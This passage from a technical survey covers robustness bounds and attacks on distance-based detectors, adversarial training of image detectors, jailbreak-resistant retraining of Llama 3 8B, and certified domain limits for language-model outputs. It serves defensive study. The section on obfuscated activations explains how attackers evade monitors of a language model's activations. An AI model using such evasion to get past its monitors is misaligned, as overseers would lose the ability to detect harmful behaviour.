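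Mahalanobis distance magnifies movement in directions where the reference data vary little. If λ is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance in the narrowest direction, the limit becomes

|D(x′) − D(x)| ≤ L · e / √λ

With λ = 0.01, √λ is 0.1, so the score can change by up to 20e. For the same margin of 0.3, the safe radius falls from 0.15 to 0.015. The limit on the score's change applies when the score is the distance D. The squared distance D² has no fixed limit, because the same change in D alters D² more when D is large.

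Covariance shrinkage can increase the radius. If the average variance is 1, mixing in 10% of the equal-variance matrix raises the smallest eigenvalue from 0.01 to 0.109, which raises the radius to about 0.05 if the margin stays at 0.3. But shrinkage also reduces distances in the narrow directions, so the margin may change.

These guarantees are useful only if L is small, and ordinary training doesn't keep it small. A contrastive loss controls where the training examples lie, but not how quickly the embedding changes between them. Multiplying the limits of a deep network's layers gives a simple upper bound on L. Twenty layers with a limit of 1.5 each give about 3,300, which reduces the radius for Euclidean distance to less than 0.0001. The true L may be far lower, so this small radius doesn't prove that an attack exists, but it guarantees almost no protection against one.

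A small Lipschitz constant L also makes subtle harm harder to detect. Training with hard negatives teaches an encoder to separate nearly identical inputs. If two inputs are 0.01 apart and the encoder places them 0.5 apart, L must be at least 50. The guaranteed radius for a margin of 0.3 is then at most 0.006. An encoder that reacts strongly to a change in one dangerous digit may therefore be easier to manipulate with other small changes.

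### Why the bound does not carry over to rewritten text

The calculation assumes that inputs can change by arbitrarily small amounts, which is nearly true of pixels but not of words. A language model represents each token by a vector, and replacing a token swaps one vector for another. If the safe radius is 0.15 and the nearest alternative token is 0.8 away, no actual rewording falls within the radius, so the guarantee is true but covers only the original text.

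Counting changed words instead gives a usable measure of an edit's size, but an attacker can still easily exceed the limit. If each replaced word can move the score by at most 0.1 and the margin is 0.3, the attacker has to replace at least three words, which is a minor edit to a 200-word message. The number of changed words is also a poor measure of how much the meaning has changed, as the bleach warning and its paraphrase showed.

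Detectors that score replies have a further problem because the attacker changes the prompt, and the model may then write a completely different reply. A Lipschitz bound on the encoder limits how much its output can change when the reply changes slightly, but it does not limit how much a new prompt can change the reply.

### Early measurements on image detectors

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) measured how much small pixel changes weakened the strongest image detectors of the time. The familiar images came from CIFAR-100 and the unfamiliar ones from CIFAR-10. Most detectors used a large pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. Fort altered 128 unfamiliar images to make them look familiar, changing each colour value by at most 1/255, which is one brightness level in an ordinary digital image.

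| Score | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.971 | 0.718 |
| CLIP, comparing images with class names | 0.947 | below 0.10 |

Human performance on this task is an AUROC of about 0.96, so Mahalanobis distance went from better than people to worse than guessing.

Relative Mahalanobis distance held up much better here, but not with every dataset. With photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar data, it fell from 0.972 to 0.432, while plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.994 to 0.345. Image size mattered more than the choice of distance. The networks required enlarged images, and the results in the table come from changes to the enlarged versions. When Fort could alter only the original 32 × 32 pixels, plain Mahalanobis distance fell only to 0.931 and the relative version to 0.901,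 so the plain version scored higher. Fort suggests that fewer pixels give an attacker less to exploit.

Averaging the scores of two networks also helped. With relative Mahalanobis distance, the pair had an AUROC of 0.786 after the attack, compared with 0.698 and 0.685 for the two networks alone. The paper lists the pair's drop in AUROC as 9.05 percentage points, but its figures of 97.69% before the attack and 78.64% after it give 19.05. Fort used one simple attack throughout, so a stronger one might reduce all these AUROCs further.

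### Training image detectors to resist attacks

Later work trains the network on attacked images. HALO, the method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues, uses familiar images with class labels and a separate collection of outliers. For each outlier x, the loss is

L = KL(f(x), U) + β · max KL(f(x), f(x + δ))

Here f(x) is the network's set of class probabilities, U gives every class the same probability, and KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The first term trains the network to give outliers nearly equal probabilities for every class. The second penalises the largest change in the probabilities that any permitted δ can cause, which encourages a small Lipschitz constant near the training examples. For familiar images, an ordinary classification loss replaces the first term, and an extra term reduces the drop in accuracy that such training usually causes.

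The next table shows published AUROCs averaged over six sets of unfamiliar images, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and attacks that change the images by up to 8/255. Outlier exposure trains on unattacked outliers. ATOM trains on attacked outliers but not on attacked familiar images. ATD is an earlier method designed to resist attacks on both.

| Method | Clean | Familiar attacked | Unfamiliar attacked | Both attacked |
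|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 0.966 | 0.030 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| ATOM | 0.967 | 0.095 | 0.646 | 0.005 |
| ATD | 0.880 | 0.661 | 0.723 | 0.489 |
| HALO | 0.911 | 0.778 | 0.796 | 0.618 |

The two methods with the best clean scores failed almost completely when both kinds of image were attacked. ATOM's results also show that a method can resist one kind of attack but not the other. HALO's clean AUROC is about 5 percentage points lower than that of outlier exposure, and its score of 0.618 under both attacks is still weak. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, no method that Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested exceeded 0.50 under both attacks.

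HALO normally measures how evenly the network spreads its probabilities, rather than a distance. When the researchers applied relative Mahalanobis distance to the same trained network, the AUROC was 0.832 on clean inputs and 0.596 under both attacks. A developer who wants a distance detector therefore can't assume that HALO's main results will apply to it.

*RODEO* (2025) reports a similar pattern for detectors trained only on familiar images. Its own method averaged an AUROC of 0.837 on clean data and 0.635 under attack, while the average for EXOE, a competing method built on CLIP, fell from 0.865 to 0.003.

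Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, avoid retraining. Their method, ROSS, makes 25 copies of an image with random noise and scores each copy with an existing detector, where higher scores mean more familiar. It then computes the median score m and the typical deviation from it, σ. The final score is

S = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + 0.05/σ)

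The constant t is set so that 95% of familiar images have a median above it. An image with a median below t keeps that median as its score. Above t, an image gets a bonus that is larger the less its scores vary under noise, because Stoica and colleagues expect noise to change the scores of unfamiliar images more. With t = 5 and m = 6, for example, an image with σ = 0.01 scores 11, and one with σ = 0.1 scores 6.5.

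Applying ROSS to fDBD, which estimates how far an image lies from a classifier's decision boundaries, improved detection under an attack that altered unfamiliar images by up to 8/255. The AUROC rose from 0.179 to 0.588 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.110 to 0.447 on CIFAR-100, where it was still worse than guessing. When ROSS used a score based on class probabilities instead, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.847 on clean images and 0.543 under the same attack.

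The researchers computed these attacks against the original detector's score, not the smoothed one. The results therefore measure protection against an attacker who ignores ROSS, and an attacker who accounts for the smoothing might do more damage. Stoica and colleagues describe the method as a first line of defence and acknowledge that stronger attacks may require adversarial training.

### Attacks on monitors of language models

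*Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) reports attacks that defeat many monitors of a language model's activations, including out-of-distribution detectors. The paper argues that these attacks work because a model can carry out the same behaviour with many different activations. If so, a reference set of known activations can't cover every way of producing a harmful reply.

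However, there are limits to what an attacker can do. In one test, where the model had to write database queries without alerting the monitors, evading two kinds of monitor at once could make the queries less accurate. The researchers also looked for activations that preserved the model's behaviour while being almost at right angles to the natural ones, but found none. A monitor that an attacker can evade may therefore still be worth having if evading it makes the harmful output less useful.

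The results described earlier for distance detectors on language models mostly concern a weaker attacker, since they come from known jailbreak methods or fixed collections of text. Good results on such data are evidence that a detector handles existing attacks and failures, but they do not show how it would perform against someone who knows its encoder, reference set and threshold.

A test of how well a detector withstands manipulation should let attackers adapt to the detector, and should count an attack as successful only if the output is still harmful. Otherwise, an attack that evades the detector by turning the reply into nonsense would count as a success. The test should also fix the false positive rate on ordinary use, because a detector can resist nearly any attack by flagging almost everything.

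### Retraining the language model with a triplet loss

Simko and colleagues instead use distances between activations to retrain the language model so that attacks are less likely to produce a harmful reply. Their method adds no detector, so reviewers have no score or alarm to examine.

The method extends circuit breakers, an earlier defence that disrupts the activations behind harmful replies. Let b and h be the original model's activations for a benign and a harmful conversation, and b′ and h′ the retrained model's. The circuit-breaker loss is

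L = α |b − b′|² + β max(0, cos(h, h′))

The first term keeps benign activations where they were, and the second moves harmful ones until they are at least 90 degrees from their original direction. Neither term specifies where the harmful activations should go or keeps them away from the benign ones.

Simko and colleagues add both requirements with two triplet losses. If c is the average of the new harmful activations in a batch, the losses are

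L_harmful = max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + m₁)

L_benign = max(0, d(b, b′) − d(b′, c) + m₂)

The harmful loss gathers the new harmful activations around c and moves them away from their old positions. The benign loss keeps benign activations near their old positions and away from c. A third term keeps the model's next-word probabilities on benign text close to their original values. Simko and colleagues show that the circuit-breaker loss is a special case with d(h′, c) and d(b′, c) set to zero.

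Models usually refuse plain harmful requests, so their activations on those requests may contain little information about how they behave when an attack works. One version of the defence therefore includes the adversarial hard negatives mentioned earlier. During training, the attack network alters the activations to make harmful replies more likely, and the model learns to resist these changes. Both versions were trained on 10,000 benign and 10,000 harmful examples.

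The main tests used Llama 3 8B. Embedding attacks alter the vectors that represent the prompt, which requires control of the model. Prompt attacks change only the prompt's text. The table shows the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded, according to two automatic judges, StrongREJECT and HarmBench.

| Defence | Embedding attack, StrongREJECT | Embedding attack, HarmBench | Prompt attack, HarmBench |
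|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 100% | 53% |
| Circuit breakers | 29% | 90% | 14% |
| Triplet loss | 12% | 66% | 0% |
| Triplet loss with hard negatives | 5% | 76% | 4% |

The paper's introduction reports that attack success fell from 29% to 5% and from 14% to 0%. The baseline for both reductions is a model already defended with circuit breakers, not the undefended model. The two results also come from different judges and different versions of the defence. Only the version with hard negatives reached 5%, and only the version without them reached 0%.

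The measured success rate of embedding attacks depends heavily on the judge. HarmBench still classified 76% of them as successful against the version with hard negatives. Simko and colleagues attribute the difference between judges to HarmBench's tendency to classify a reply by its opening, even if the rest is incoherent. This is plausible because these defences often make the model produce nonsense after it has started to comply.

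The samples are also small. The embedding tests covered 41 requests, so 29% is twelve requests and 5% is two. The prompt attack covered 80 requests, and a defence that actually fails almost 4% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of showing no failures in a sample that size.

The retrained models kept most of their general ability. They solved 74% to 75% of school mathematics problems, compared with 75% for the original model and 49% for a model trained with RepBend, a rival defence. The defence worked less well on Mistral 7B. Embedding attacks succeeded 34% of the time under StrongREJECT scoring, compared with 41% for circuit breakers, but 98% of the time under HarmBench scoring, compared with 85% for circuit breakers.

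Simko and colleagues warn that their method isn't guaranteed to stop every attack and that attackers could succeed more often by making more attempts. A retrained model may also answer incoherently if it mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. Training the version with hard negatives took up to 12 hours on one high-end processor, and they caution that this may limit its use on much larger models.

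### Bounding the probability of off-domain output

The evidence for all the defences so far comes from tests against particular attacks. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, prove a bound that holds for every possible prompt. It limits the probability that an assistant with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions, will give any particular response outside that domain.

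Their system, VALID, uses two language models. A capable model L answers the user's prompt x. A small guide model G, trained only on text from the intended domain, gives the probability of the response y without seeing the prompt. If y has N tokens, the system accepts it only if

log₂ [ L(y|x) / G(y) ] ≤ kN

where k sets how strict the test is. If the response fails, L writes another, up to T times, after which the system declines to answer.

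The bound follows in two steps. The system can output y only if L(y|x) ≤ 2ᵏᴺ · G(y). Each attempt produces y with probability L(y|x), so T attempts produce it with probability at most T · L(y|x). The probability M(y|x) that the whole system outputs y therefore satisfies

M(y|x) ≤ T · 2ᵏᴺ · G(y)

The prompt doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no choice of prompt can raise the limit.

When a response has 20 tokens, k = 5 and T = 1, the bound depends on how likely G finds each token. If the response is off-domain and G gives each token a probability of 0.001, the bound is 2¹⁰⁰ · 0.001²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If it is on-topic and G gives each token 0.05, the bound is about 12,000. A probability can't exceed 1, so this bound doesn't stop the system from producing the on-topic response.

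Like a distance detector, VALID compares a response with known behaviour, but it uses probabilities instead of embeddings. In the medical test, the language model L was Llama 3 8B, and the guide model G had 184 million parameters. The off-domain responses came from a collection of general questions and answers with the medical categories removed. To guarantee that the probability of producing each of these responses was at most 10⁻⁵, the system had to reject 15% of genuine medical responses. On a medical benchmark, the share of questions that the model answered correctly and the system accepted fell from 73.4% without a guarantee to 66.7% with this one. A guarantee of 10⁻¹⁰ reduced it to 47.7%. The developer also has to train the guide model, run it on every response, and supply the computation for up to T attempts.

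The guarantee limits the chance of each off-domain response separately, not the total chance of producing one. Emde and colleagues suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹ for a service that receives ten requests a second and can tolerate one off-domain response a year. That service handles about 315 million requests a year, so any particular off-domain response would appear at most about 0.3 times a year on average. But if 1,000 different off-domain responses were all at the limit, the service could produce about 315 of them a year. Far more than 1,000 such responses are possible, and the researchers acknowledge they can't compute a useful bound on the total. They calculate the guarantee on a finite set of examples, so an off-domain response outside that set may have a much looser bound.

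The bound also doesn't separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The guide model may give a tenfold dose nearly the same probability as the correct one, because both are medical text. Emde and colleagues say that VALID probably can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings. It can also miss a response that is wrong only in context. "Once a year" is a reasonable answer from a tax assistant to a question about filing returns, but the guide model would give it the same probability if the user had asked how often to shower.
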